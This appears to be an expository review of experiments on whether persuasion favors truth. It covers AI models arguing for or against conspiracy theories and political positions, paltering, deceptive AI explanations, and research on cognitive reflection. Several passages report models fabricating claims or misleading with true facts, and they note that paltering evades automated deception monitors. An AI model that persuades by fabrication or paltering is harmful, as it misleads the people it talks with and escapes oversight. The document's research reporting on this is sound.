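The instruction that weakened bunking in Study 3 required each of the model's statements to be true but still let it argue for a false theory, so the study measured how well a persuader does under that constraint.

Claim-level truth is whether each statement in an argument is true, and conclusion-level truth is whether the argument's conclusion is true. An argument can use only true statements to support the false conclusion that NASA faked the Moon landings. For example, the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, the astronauts' photographs show a black sky without stars, and NASA cannot find its original tapes of the first landing and probably erased them. The photographs show no stars because the astronauts set their cameras for a brightly lit surface, and recordings of the television broadcast survive. The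 argument also leaves out the hundreds of kilograms of lunar rock that laboratories around the world have examined.

An argument for a true conclusion can also rely on false statements. In Study 1, Costello and colleagues told a model without safeguards to debunk conspiracy theories, and about 12 percent of the factual claims it made to support its case were false.

Paltering is misleading someone with true statements. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful paltering*, distinguished it from lying and from merely staying silent. In their negotiation experiments, many people preferred paltering to lying outright. Palterers tended to defend themselves by pointing out that each statement was true, but the people they had misled cared about the false impression. The persuader who described five positive trials of a plant extract and left out all the negative ones was paltering.

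### Whether false claims persuade better than true ones

A persuader who is free to lie might do better because an invented fact can be more striking than a real one. The largest body of evidence on this comes from politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain with 76,977 participants (42,357 different people, as some took part more than once). Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position, then rated the statements again. The positions covered 707 issues, in areas such as healthcare and immigration.

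The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. About 81 percent of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

The settings that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive of eight instructions, which told the model to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence, was 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed that instruction, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier GPT-4o, but its share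 of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

Accuracy also fell when the researchers optimized open models for persuasion. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply to the participant. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training models to imitate successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and hardly changed persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. The averages across all the conversations were 9.4 points and 16 percent.

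Inaccurate claims may have caused the extra persuasion or merely accompanied it. The most persuasive systems also made far more claims, about 22.5 per conversation compared with an average of 5.6. Because 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate, they made nearly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with about 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate in the average conversation. The extra persuasion could therefore have come from the additional accurate claims, or from the number of claims alone.

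David Rand, who also worked on this study, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that models persuade by making many factual claims, and that a model that runs out of accurate evidence starts "grasping at straws and making up claims". In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, he said, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." On this account, inaccuracy is a by-product of making so many claims.

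Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether invented facts make a model more persuasive by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary instruction to present facts, and it became 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was weak because the instruction added so few false claims, only half a claim in a conversation with 20. Across the study's eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Even if a false claim persuaded twice as well as a true one, replacing half a true claim with half a false one would add only 0.15 points, too little for the experiment to detect.

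In a more informative comparison across all the experimental conditions, the researchers controlled for the total number of claims and found no significant positive relationship between the number of inaccurate claims and persuasion in any of the three experiments. Studies 1 and 2 of Costello and colleagues fit this result, since the model without safeguards was no more persuasive than the standard model when debunking, although a larger share of its claims were false (11.8 against 4.5 percent).

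Even if false claims persuade no better than true ones, they may persuade just as well, which would undermine the belief that argument favors truth. If listeners recognized invented evidence, they would discount it, so conversations with more false claims should have persuaded less. The absence of a positive relationship between false claims and persuasion doesn't establish that the two kinds of claim persuade equally well, because false claims could still persuade slightly less. The philosopher Adina Roskies told Scientific American that people are "swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy".

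### Accuracy and political side

Hackenburg and colleagues could not measure a truth advantage, because positions on taxes or immigration are not simply true or false. A companion experiment by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, described in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), could not measure one either. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The models moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale and were more persuasive when they gave specific evidence.

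The models had instructions to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But those arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, in every country and across different models. Vargiu and Nai think the models' knowledge may be unbalanced. The models may also repeat whatever each candidate's supporters write most often, or the automated fact-checker may have been stricter with one side. Costello and colleagues, who used the same fact-checking procedure, report that its verdicts closely match those of professional fact-checkers. This makes a large bias less likely but does not rule out a small one.

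The same instruction to be factual left one side with more errors than the other, which bears on whether argument favors truth. A persuader assigned a position to defend will find accurate support more easily for some positions than for others. If one of two positions is false, as with most conspiracy theories, an instruction to be accurate should weaken the case for the false one more.

### A model told to use only accurate arguments

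Study 3 tested this with 818 participants and the standard GPT-4o. It repeated Study 2 but removed permission to invent evidence. For both bunking and debunking, the new instructions told the model that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments and should aim for both accuracy and persuasion. The researchers then had a model with web search rate each claim that supported the assigned side, and they counted claims that scored below 40 out of 100 as false. The table gives the results alongside those of the earlier studies, with belief changes in points.

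| | False claims when bunking | Rise in belief | False claims when debunking | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 | 11.8% | 12.1 |
| Study 2, standard model | 22.8% | 11.9 | 4.5% | 12.9 |
| Study 3, accurate arguments only | 5.9% | 4.6 | 4.0% | 11.0 |

The small decline in debunking could easily be due to chance. The truth advantage in Study 3 was 6.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3.4 to 9.5. Costello and colleagues label the Study 3 results exploratory because they didn't register the study in advance, although they had chosen the new instruction before collecting any data.

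The participants in Study 3 were also younger, averaging 48 years old, compared with 59 in the earlier studies. This probably doesn't explain the weaker bunking, because age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed, and a less persuadable group should have resisted debunking too. The age difference also doesn't bias the comparison of bunking with debunking within Study 3, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other.

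Part of the decline came from the model complying less often. It did not advocate the theory in 14.8 percent of the bunking conversations, whereas it failed to argue against the theory in only 0.5 percent of the debunking conversations. The researchers read 60 of the bunking conversations in which the model hadn't advocated the theory and found that it had often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the conversations where the model didn't advocate the theory.

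The model's case was also weaker when it did advocate the theory. In those conversations, bunking kept 64 percent of its effect in Study 2, a rise of about 7.6 points. A weighted average of the two kinds of conversation gives 0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4, or about 4.3 points, close to the 4.6 that the study found. The weaker case alone would have reduced the rise from 11.9 points to about 7.6, and the model's changes of side reduced it further to 4.6. Costello and colleagues write that the accuracy instruction worked largely by lowering compliance, but on these figures the weaker case was responsible for roughly half of the decline.

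Comparing the compliant bunking conversations with all the debunking conversations would be unfair, because GPT-4o probably declined to defend the most absurd theories, and the debunking conversations include theories like those. The researchers therefore also determined which debunking conversations involved theories the model would have argued for if told to, and kept only those. In this matched group of 740 people, debunking moved beliefs 3.1 points further than bunking, with an interval from 0.06 to 6.12.

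That smaller figure is the best available estimate of how much truth helps a persuader that argues its assigned side and whose individual claims are honest. It's about the size of the advantage in the Great Wall example, and its uncertainty range only just excludes zero. The other half of the 6.4-point advantage came from a persuader that stopped arguing its assigned side.

The honest bunking model still seems to have had plenty of claims to make. Across both sides, conversations in Study 3 contained about 12 concrete factual claims relevant to the theory, compared with 12.6 in Study 2. The model probably lacked decisive evidence. A dishonest advocate can quote a confession that nobody made, while an honest advocate of the same theory has to rely on details like a suspicious date or a missing file. The true side rarely needs to invent such evidence, which would explain why having to be honest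 weakened it so little. This fits the usual argument for expecting truth to win, and Study 3 is the first of the bunking experiments in which truth clearly won, as measured by average beliefs.

### What paltering can still do

A rise of 7.6 points is still considerable for a persuader that is almost always accurate. Costello and colleagues think the model paltered by emphasizing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. They infer this from the accuracy ratings and did not count misleading omissions directly.

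Nearly 6 percent of the bunking model's claims were still outright false, or less than one per conversation. These falsehoods probably don't account for most of the model's effect on belief. In Study 3, the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 5.1 points, slightly more than the average for all bunking conversations in that study. In Study 2, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 11.5 points, also close to that study's average.

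These results seem to conflict, because if accurate bunking worked so well in Study 2, requiring accuracy should have made little difference in Study 3. The most accurate conversations in Study 2 may have been about theories with unusually good evidence, which would have made them more persuasive too. The new instruction may also have changed more than accuracy. A model that has to weigh factual accuracy against persuasion may hedge more and mention objections, and both would weaken its case even if every claim in the Study 2 version had been true. The researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same theory to a model that is allowed to mislead with true facts but not to lie, and to a model that must also disclose the main evidence against its side.

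Paltering is harder to catch than lying. A fact-checker can look up a false claim without knowing the rest of the conversation, but has to know what the speaker left out to catch a palter. The fact-checker in the 2024 debunking study would have passed a skilled palterer too. Costello and colleagues expect automated systems that monitor models for deception to have the same difficulty. Speaking about political persuasion, Rand told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

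### Models that choose their own limits

In Study 3 the researchers imposed the truth constraint. The instructions in Study 4 again allowed lying, so any restraint had to come from the models' training. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the participant's theory.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Share of claims that were false | Belief change, in points |
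|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and declined the task in another 15.6 percent. People who talked with the model came away believing their theory less.

The other three models made false claims far more often than GPT-4o had in Study 2, when 22.8 percent of its claims were false. Among these three, Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest share of false claims and produced the largest rise in belief. Three models that differ in many other ways are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is another reason to doubt that lying more makes a model more persuasive.

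GPT-5.2's behavior doesn't show whether its training taught it to follow the evidence or to oppose conspiracy theories as a category. In the first case, it should defend a true conspiracy theory such as MK Ultra, and in the second, it would try to talk people out of believing it. Very few of the participants' theories were true, so the study couldn't distinguish between these possibilities. A model that opposed every conspiracy theory would look honest in this experiment while being wrong about the true ones.

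### Is lying a form of argument?

Defenders of the original belief can reply that most of these experiments tested something other than logical debate, which is what Alexander called an asymmetric weapon. On this view, nobody expects forged evidence to favor the truth, and a model that wins by inventing documents wins by fraud, so its success is not a failure of argument.

The reply is fair to Alexander, and it correctly describes the instructions in Studies 1, 2 and 4, which permitted lying. But a listener mid-conversation can't tell whether an argument rests on real or invented evidence. If argument favors truth except when somebody is lying, she can rely on the rule only when she already knows that nobody is. The bunking models also depended on fraud less than the reply implies. In Study 2, more than three quarters of the claims the model made for the theories were not false by the researchers'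 standard.

Study 3 comes closest to testing the amended belief, that argument favors truth when both sides have to be honest. Its results partly support that belief, but how strongly depends on whether the model's changes of side count as argument. A persuader that drops a bad case after looking at the facts comes closer to Alexander's standards for a productive debate than one that never does. If those conversations count, the full 6.4 points support the belief. But the model changed sides on its own, not because listeners spotted a weak argument. The 3.1 points from the matched comparison are the better measure of whether listeners respond better to true conclusions.

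A defender of the belief that argument favors truth could go further and rule out paltering, on the grounds that deliberately leaving out the other side's best evidence isn't honest argument either. That would probably restore most of truth's missing advantage, but it would also change what the belief is about. A model that avoided paltering could not make a case that leaves a false impression as a whole, and nearly any case for a false theory would. It could then obey the rule only by giving up the assignment, as GPT-5.2 mostly did. Truth would win nearly every time because the persuader refused to argue for anything else, whether or not the listener could tell a good argument from a bad one.

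## Whether careful thinking helps people tell true arguments from false ones

People who could recognize misleading arguments would not have to rely on persuaders to avoid making them. Schools try to teach careful thinking, and many people hope it gives this ability. It is hard to test whether it does, because someone who learns to doubt everything will also believe fewer falsehoods.

### Discernment and resistance

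Suppose a woman reads 100 claims, half of them true, and accepts 70 percent of the true ones and 50 percent of the false ones. After a course on misinformation, she accepts 50 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false ones. Her teacher can accurately report that her belief in false claims fell by 20 percentage points, but her belief in true claims fell by the same amount. She judges 60 of the 100 claims correctly both before and after the course.

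The course increased her resistance, making her less likely to be persuaded by any claim or argument, true or false. However, it did not improve her truth discernment, which is how much more she accepts true claims than false ones.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Gap | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 0.52 |
| After the course | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 0.52 |
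| If she had become more discerning | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 1.05 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, a method that researchers first developed to describe how well radar operators told aircraft from noise. Imagine that each claim strikes her as more or less plausible. True claims seem more plausible on average, but individual claims of both kinds scatter around their averages in bell curves that overlap. She accepts a claim if its plausibility is above her threshold. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of that scatter, and it doesn't depend on where she puts the threshold. Researchers can work it out from the shares of claims she accepts:

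sensitivity = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, 0.52 for 70 percent and −0.52 for 30 percent. Her sensitivity was therefore 0.52 − 0 = 0.52 before the course and 0 − (−0.52) = 0.52 after it. Only her threshold changed, rising by 0.52 standard deviations.

The gap in percentage points usually leads to the same conclusion, but it can mislead near the ends of the scale. A reader who accepts 95 percent of true claims and 75 percent of false ones also has a gap of 20 points, but a sensitivity of 0.97.

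Whether a higher threshold helps depends on how much of what a person reads is false. If 90 of the 100 claims were false, the course would raise the woman's correct judgments from 52 to 68. If 90 were true, it would lower them from 68 to 52. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues point out in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) that most information people encounter is true, so people have good reason to keep a low threshold.

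The same confusion occurs in real evaluations. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-examined an intervention that had seemed to make people better at spotting misinformation. They found that participants had only become more likely to call news false, whether or not it was true.

Hubeny and colleagues use the term "myside bias" for having a lower threshold for believing claims that suit one's opinions than for claims that don't. A partisan with this bias may be good at telling true from false on neutral subjects and still believe many false claims that favor their side.

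### Thinking too little, or thinking for one's own side

The usual measure of careful thinking is the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The score is the number of questions a person gets right, and *The effects of ideology and cognitive reflection on evidence gathering behavior* cites research showing that people's scores are stable over time.

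In their 2019 paper *Lazy, not biased*, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that people believe false news mainly because they don't stop to think about it. They found that people with higher reflection scores believed false headlines less, even headlines that suited their politics. Bence Bago and colleagues then tested this inattention account by experiment. They had people judge headlines under time pressure while holding a pattern in memory, then judge the same headlines again with unlimited time. With time to think, people believed the false headlines less and the true ones about as much as before. The extra time therefore improved discernment rather than resistance, which would have lowered belief in both.

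*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found that people in a hurry were worse at telling true from false but no more inclined to call everything true. The same experiment also complicates the inattention account. If reflective people did better because they pause to think, time pressure should have removed much of their lead, but the lead was about as large with it as without it. The reflection test may therefore partly measure knowledge or general ability, which people have whether or not they pause.

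Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a less hopeful account, in which people who reason well use that ability to defend the side they are already on. In his best-known experiment, with several colleagues, Americans read a table of invented results and said what it showed. The table was designed to mislead people who looked only at the largest numbers. For example, a table might show that 200 patients improved with a skin cream and 80 got worse, while 100 improved without it and 20 got worse. Only 71 percent of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 83 percent of those who didn't, but the cream seems to work because 200 is the largest number.

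People who were good with numbers read the table correctly more often than others when it was about skin cream, but when it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, they did so mainly if the correct reading suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate partisans disagreed with each other more than the least numerate did. Kahan called this motivated numeracy. It would weaken the hope that teaching people to reason will bring them to agree on the facts.

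Sultan and colleagues report that later studies with large, representative samples failed to replicate the effect. They add that researchers have used the term for several different abilities, including numeracy, education and intelligence, which makes the findings hard to compare.

Their own meta-analysis tested both accounts by pooling the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments about whether news headlines were true. On average, people judged 68 percent of headlines correctly, and their sensitivity was 1.19. Those with higher reflection scores had higher sensitivity (a coefficient of 0.66, with a 95 percent interval from 0.52 to 0.81). They were also somewhat more inclined to call any headline false, so a study that used only false headlines would have made reflection look more useful than it is. Hubeny and colleagues later found the same link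 between reflection and sensitivity in two further studies, one about politics and one about Covid-19 vaccines.

There was also some support for Kahan. People of both parties were readier to believe headlines that suited their side, and this tendency was slightly stronger among more reflective people (an interaction of 0.16, from 0.09 to 0.24). Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is so small. Hubeny and colleagues found no trait with a robust link to myside bias, but their first study aimed for only 250 participants and could easily have missed an effect of that size.

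Reflective people can be better at telling true claims from false ones and also more biased. Suppose a reflective partisan has a sensitivity of 1.4, a less reflective one has a sensitivity of 0.8, and each has a neutral threshold halfway between the averages for true and false claims. For claims they would like to be true, the reflective partisan lowers her threshold by 0.3 standard deviations and the other lowers his by 0.1. She then accepts 34 percent of the falsehoods that suit her, and he accepts 38 percent of those that suit him. Although her bias is three times as large, she accepts fewer falsehoods because her sensitivity is higher, which fits Pennycook and Rand's finding about congenial headlines.

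Now suppose someone makes the falsehoods more convincing until neither partisan can tell them from truths, so both have a sensitivity of zero. With the same thresholds, she accepts 62 percent of the falsehoods that suit her and he accepts 54 percent. She now does worse than he does, because only the bias is left. Reflection helps only while true and false claims differ in some way that a careful thinker can detect, and a persuader who can invent evidence can remove that difference.

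Formal education seems to help less than reflection. In the meta-analysis, it had at most a very small effect on sensitivity (0.07, from 0.00 to 0.13), and more educated people were slightly more inclined to call headlines true. Sultan and colleagues call the weak effect on sensitivity striking, since education should teach critical thinking, among other things. They also concede that nobody is sure what the reflection test measures, so teachers can't work out what to teach from the strong result for reflection.

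In these studies, people judge individual headlines that no one is arguing for. Many false headlines are also implausible to anyone who considers whether the event is likely. An argument gives the listener reasons to believe a claim, and those reasons may be false too.

### Why a strong argument need not be a true one

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s to explain when people respond to reasons. "Elaboration" means thinking about a message and relating it to what one already knows. The model predicts that people who are willing and able to elaborate respond mainly to the quality of the arguments, while others rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker is an expert.

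In a 1981 experiment by Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman, college students heard a proposal to require seniors to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some heard strong arguments, based on statistics, and others heard weak ones, based on opinions and anecdotes. Within each group, some students believed the exam would begin the following year, when they would have to take it, and others believed it was ten years away. Students who expected to take the exam responded mostly to the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mostly to whether the source was an expert.

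Petty and Cacioppo tested arguments on readers beforehand and counted an argument as strong if people who thought about it had mostly favorable thoughts. A well-made false argument can meet that standard as well as a true one, so their finding that people who think hard notice strong arguments doesn't show that those people can tell true arguments from false ones.

The model therefore predicts that careful thinkers will be less persuaded by poor arguments and more persuaded by good-looking ones. This makes them better at telling true conclusions from false ones if false conclusions usually come with poor arguments. If an AI system can write good-looking arguments for either side, careful thinking makes people more responsive to both.

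Jones and colleagues used the elaboration likelihood model to predict that truth would help an unreliable assistant more than a reliable one, because people who had already caught an assistant giving wrong answers would think harder about what it said next. Their first experiment, with 123 students, did not support this prediction. Measured by changes in confidence, truth helped an assistant that had always been wrong less than it helped one that had always been right or one that had been right half the time. Because truth had no overall advantage in that experiment, they warn against reading much into either comparison.

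### Explanations written to deceive

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested whether reflection protects people from an AI persuader. They measured both reflection and persuasion in 1,192 Americans, some of whom received false explanations. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating they saw feedback from an AI system and could change their answer. Half of the feedback was wrong. Some participants saw only a verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw a reason, which the researchers had produced with GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than the ones behind ChatGPT.

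About half of the participants rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. One trivia example in the preprint seems to be mislabeled. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The main results concern headlines. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), covers the 589 people who rated headlines.

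A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and a false explanation raised it by a further 0.32. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and false explanations lowered it more. Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive, because people changed their ratings by 0.29 to 0.40 points more after reading them than after reading honest ones.

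That conclusion is probably too strong. Danry and colleagues measured how much people changed their ratings, regardless of direction, and honest feedback often leaves little room for change. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4, for example, can go up by only one point. Since people do better than chance with headlines even without help, deceptive feedback will contradict them more often than honest feedback does. This could produce the whole difference even if readers found both kinds of explanation equally convincing. Danry and colleagues also did not plan the comparison in advance. The extra effect of adding a false explanation to a wrong verdict is better evidence, because both groups saw the same wrong verdict.

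The researchers also sorted the explanations by logical validity, meaning whether the verdict has to be true whenever the explanation is true. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said the organization had announced a bus tour for a different campaign. Even if it had, that wouldn't show that the headline was true.

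Invalid explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones. In one sentence, the preprint describes this as an increase in belief, but its heading, conclusion and negative coefficient all indicate a decrease. Readers apparently noticed, at least sometimes, that a reason didn't support the AI system's verdict. When the AI system called true headlines false, whether the explanation was valid made no significant difference.

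Noticing bad reasoning is a form of discernment, but it doesn't detect false premises. Danry and colleagues deliberately chose roughly equal numbers of valid and invalid explanations for both the honest and the deceptive sets, so validity was no guide to truth in their experiment. A reader who rejected every invalid explanation would have rejected about as many honest ones as deceptive ones, and would have become harder to persuade but no better at telling the two apart. Outside the experiment, checking logic helps only if false conclusions come with worse logic, and a persuader who can invent premises can argue validly for a false conclusion.

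Higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test gave no detectable protection against wrong verdicts, with or without explanations, which is surprising given the strong link in Sultan and colleagues' meta-analysis. Danry and colleagues suggest that people may defer to a system that seems to be checking facts for them, or that reflective people were already judging headlines as well as they could. The study may also have been too insensitive to detect an effect, since it used only three reflection questions. But the result is what one would expect if reflection works mostly by asking whether a claim is plausible, because a false explanation gives readers a ready reason to think it is.

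After a false explanation, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline believed false headlines more than others did, by 0.18 points for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge. Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI system's feedback, so reading a convincing explanation may instead have made them feel more knowledgeable.

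### Who is harder to move in conversation

Jones and colleagues gave participants in three experiments a questionnaire about traits that make people easy to persuade. Of its ten scales, only need for cognition, which measures how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking, was reliably linked to what happened in the conversations. For each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, the model's success in changing people's answers was 3.9 percentage points lower, and the change in their confidence was 3.6 points smaller. The link with confidence remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing ten scales, while the link with changed answers fell just short (p = .054).

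Jones and colleagues linked need for cognition to resistance to persuasion, but they estimated the effect across true and false answers together, so the result doesn't show whether the trait helps people reach the truth. Suppose 50 of 100 people start with the right answer and 50 with the wrong one, and a model argues against each person's answer. If it persuades 80 percent of each group, 40 people move to the right answer and 10 keep it, so 50 end up right. If the people are more resistant and the model persuades only 60 percent of each group, 30 move to the right answer and 20 keep it. The total is still 50 because the added resistance protects 10 people from a mistake and leaves 10 others in one.

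Need for cognition might also improve discernment, but this result can't show whether it does. Other research gives no strong reason to expect a large effect. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* notes that in some studies, need for cognition has a weak or inconsistent link with belief in misinformation once researchers control for general cognitive ability.

By contrast, participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more accurately before the conversations but were no harder to persuade during them. Jones and colleagues suggest that a willingness to think carefully may be more useful than expertise for resisting persuasion. That may be right about resistance, but it doesn't follow that expertise is useless. An expert who is harder to talk into wrong answers and easier to talk into right ones would be a better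 judge than a novice, but could look just as persuadable when the two kinds of answer are averaged. This average is the measure on which need for cognition looks helpful, and it could hide a real ability to tell true arguments from false ones.

Costello and colleagues have the most data on this question because they pooled their four studies of bunking and debunking. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics at once for those that predict the size of an effect. For each participant, they estimated the swing, which is the difference between what the person's belief would be after the case for the conspiracy theory and after the case against it. The swing was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter.

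More educated participants had a slightly smaller swing, by 1.6 points. The p-value of .042 is weak evidence, because the researchers examined about ten characteristics. If none of them mattered, there would still be a roughly 40 percent chance that at least one would reach the usual .05 level.

Even if the effect is real, it is an effect on resistance to persuasion, because the swing adds movement toward the truth to movement away from it. A listener who moves 12 points in each direction has a swing of 24, and so does one who moves 16 points toward the truth and 8 away from it, but only the second shows any discernment. Education could shrink the swing by making people harder to talk into false theories, harder to talk out of them, or both.

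Attitudes toward AI mattered more than education did. The swing was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation of trust in AI, and people with more trust moved more in both directions. Frequent AI users had a swing 4.2 points smaller. Experience with chatbots may teach people to be wary of them, or people who are hard to impress may use them more. Either way, people who are wary of a model will discount both its lies and its accurate corrections.

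One result does look like discernment. Women moved 4.1 points more than men when the model argued against a conspiracy theory, but the difference was not significant when it argued for one. Since almost all the theories were false, women seem to have been more responsive than men only to the true side.

Studies of news headlines suggest another explanation. Sultan and colleagues found that women and men were equally good at telling true news from false, but women were slightly more likely to call any headline false. Someone with that tendency would be easier to talk out of a conspiracy theory, whether or not it was true. Because so few of the theories in these experiments were true, that tendency would look the same as good judgment.

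## Whether more skilled persuaders shrink the advantage of truth

Truth can lose its advantage if persuaders get better at defending falsehoods, even if listeners' judgment never changes. Whether that happens depends on what persuasive skill consists of.

In the earlier example of weak and strong persuaders, the advantage of truth could either grow or shrink with skill. It grows if skill helps persuaders find and explain the strongest support for a position, because they then gain most when they are right. It shrinks if skilled persuaders can make any position sound well supported, since that helps them most when they are wrong.

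### Why percentages can mislead

Researchers usually report the truth advantage as a gap in percentage points, and that gap tends to narrow as persuasion rates approach 100 percent. Suppose a weak persuader convinces 50 percent of listeners when arguing for false claims and 73 percent when arguing for true ones, while a strong persuader convinces 95 and 98 percent. The gap falls from 23 points to 3, but the strong persuader could have gained at most 5 points by arguing for true claims. The smaller gap therefore doesn't by itself show that skill weakens the advantage of truth.

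Statisticians get around this by using log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 50 percent means odds of 1 and 73 percent means odds of about 2.7. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

They are 0 at 50 percent and have no upper or lower limit.

| | Arguing for false claims | Arguing for true claims | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
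|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak persuader | 50% (log-odds 0) | 73% (log-odds 1) | 23 | 1 |
| Strong persuader | 95% (log-odds 3) | 98% (log-odds 4) | 3 | 1 |

On this scale the two persuaders have the same truth advantage, because arguing for a true claim multiplies each one's odds of success by about 2.7.

The log-odds scale is better for finding out whether listeners still respond to truth at all, but percentages matter more to the listener. Suppose half of the claims that each persuader defends are true. Listeners who give in to the weak persuader then accept a true claim 59 percent of the time (73 ÷ 123), compared with 51 percent (98 ÷ 193) for the strong one. The strong persuader's truth advantage shows up almost entirely among the few listeners who hold out. The claims they reject are true a little more than a quarter of the time, compared with about a third for the weak persuader. A constant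 advantage in log-odds therefore does little to help the great majority of listeners, who give in.

### People and GPT-5 on the same questions

In the last of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues compared human persuaders with OpenAI's GPT-5 on questions that have one right and one wrong answer. Some listeners talked with GPT-5 and others with another participant, who had already answered the same questions. A computer chose which answer the persuader had to defend. In the 263 conversations used for the main comparison, the persuader argued against the listener's own answer, and listeners were on average 90 percent confident in their answers.

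| Persuader | Persuasion rate, right answer | Persuasion rate, wrong answer | Gap in points | Estimated gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 33% | 32 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 | 0.86 |

GPT-5 did 13 points better than people when defending right answers and 30 points better when defending wrong ones, as we would expect if skill replaces evidence. The advantage of defending right answers was about half as large for GPT-5 as for people in percentage points, but about two thirds as large in log-odds.

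Even this smaller difference could be due to chance. The truth advantage was statistically significant for people (p = .001) and narrowly missed significance for GPT-5 (p = .060), but that does not show that the two advantages differ. Jones and colleagues tested the difference directly and estimated that people's advantage was larger by 0.61 log-odds (p = .271), which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.5 to 1.7. The experiment is therefore compatible with GPT-5 having a somewhat larger truth advantage than people, and also with GPT-5 having none.

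GPT-5 was better than people both at supporting right answers and at inventing support for wrong ones. When people defended the right answer, they still made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5. One person supported a true answer by claiming that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. GPT-5 also used mathematics in 59 percent of its conversations, compared with 13 percent for people. This kind of skill multiplies evidence because it consists of knowing why the right answer is right. But GPT-5 was also slightly more likely to invent support for wrong answers. It made false statements in 96 percent of the conversations in which it defended one, compared with 88 percent for people.

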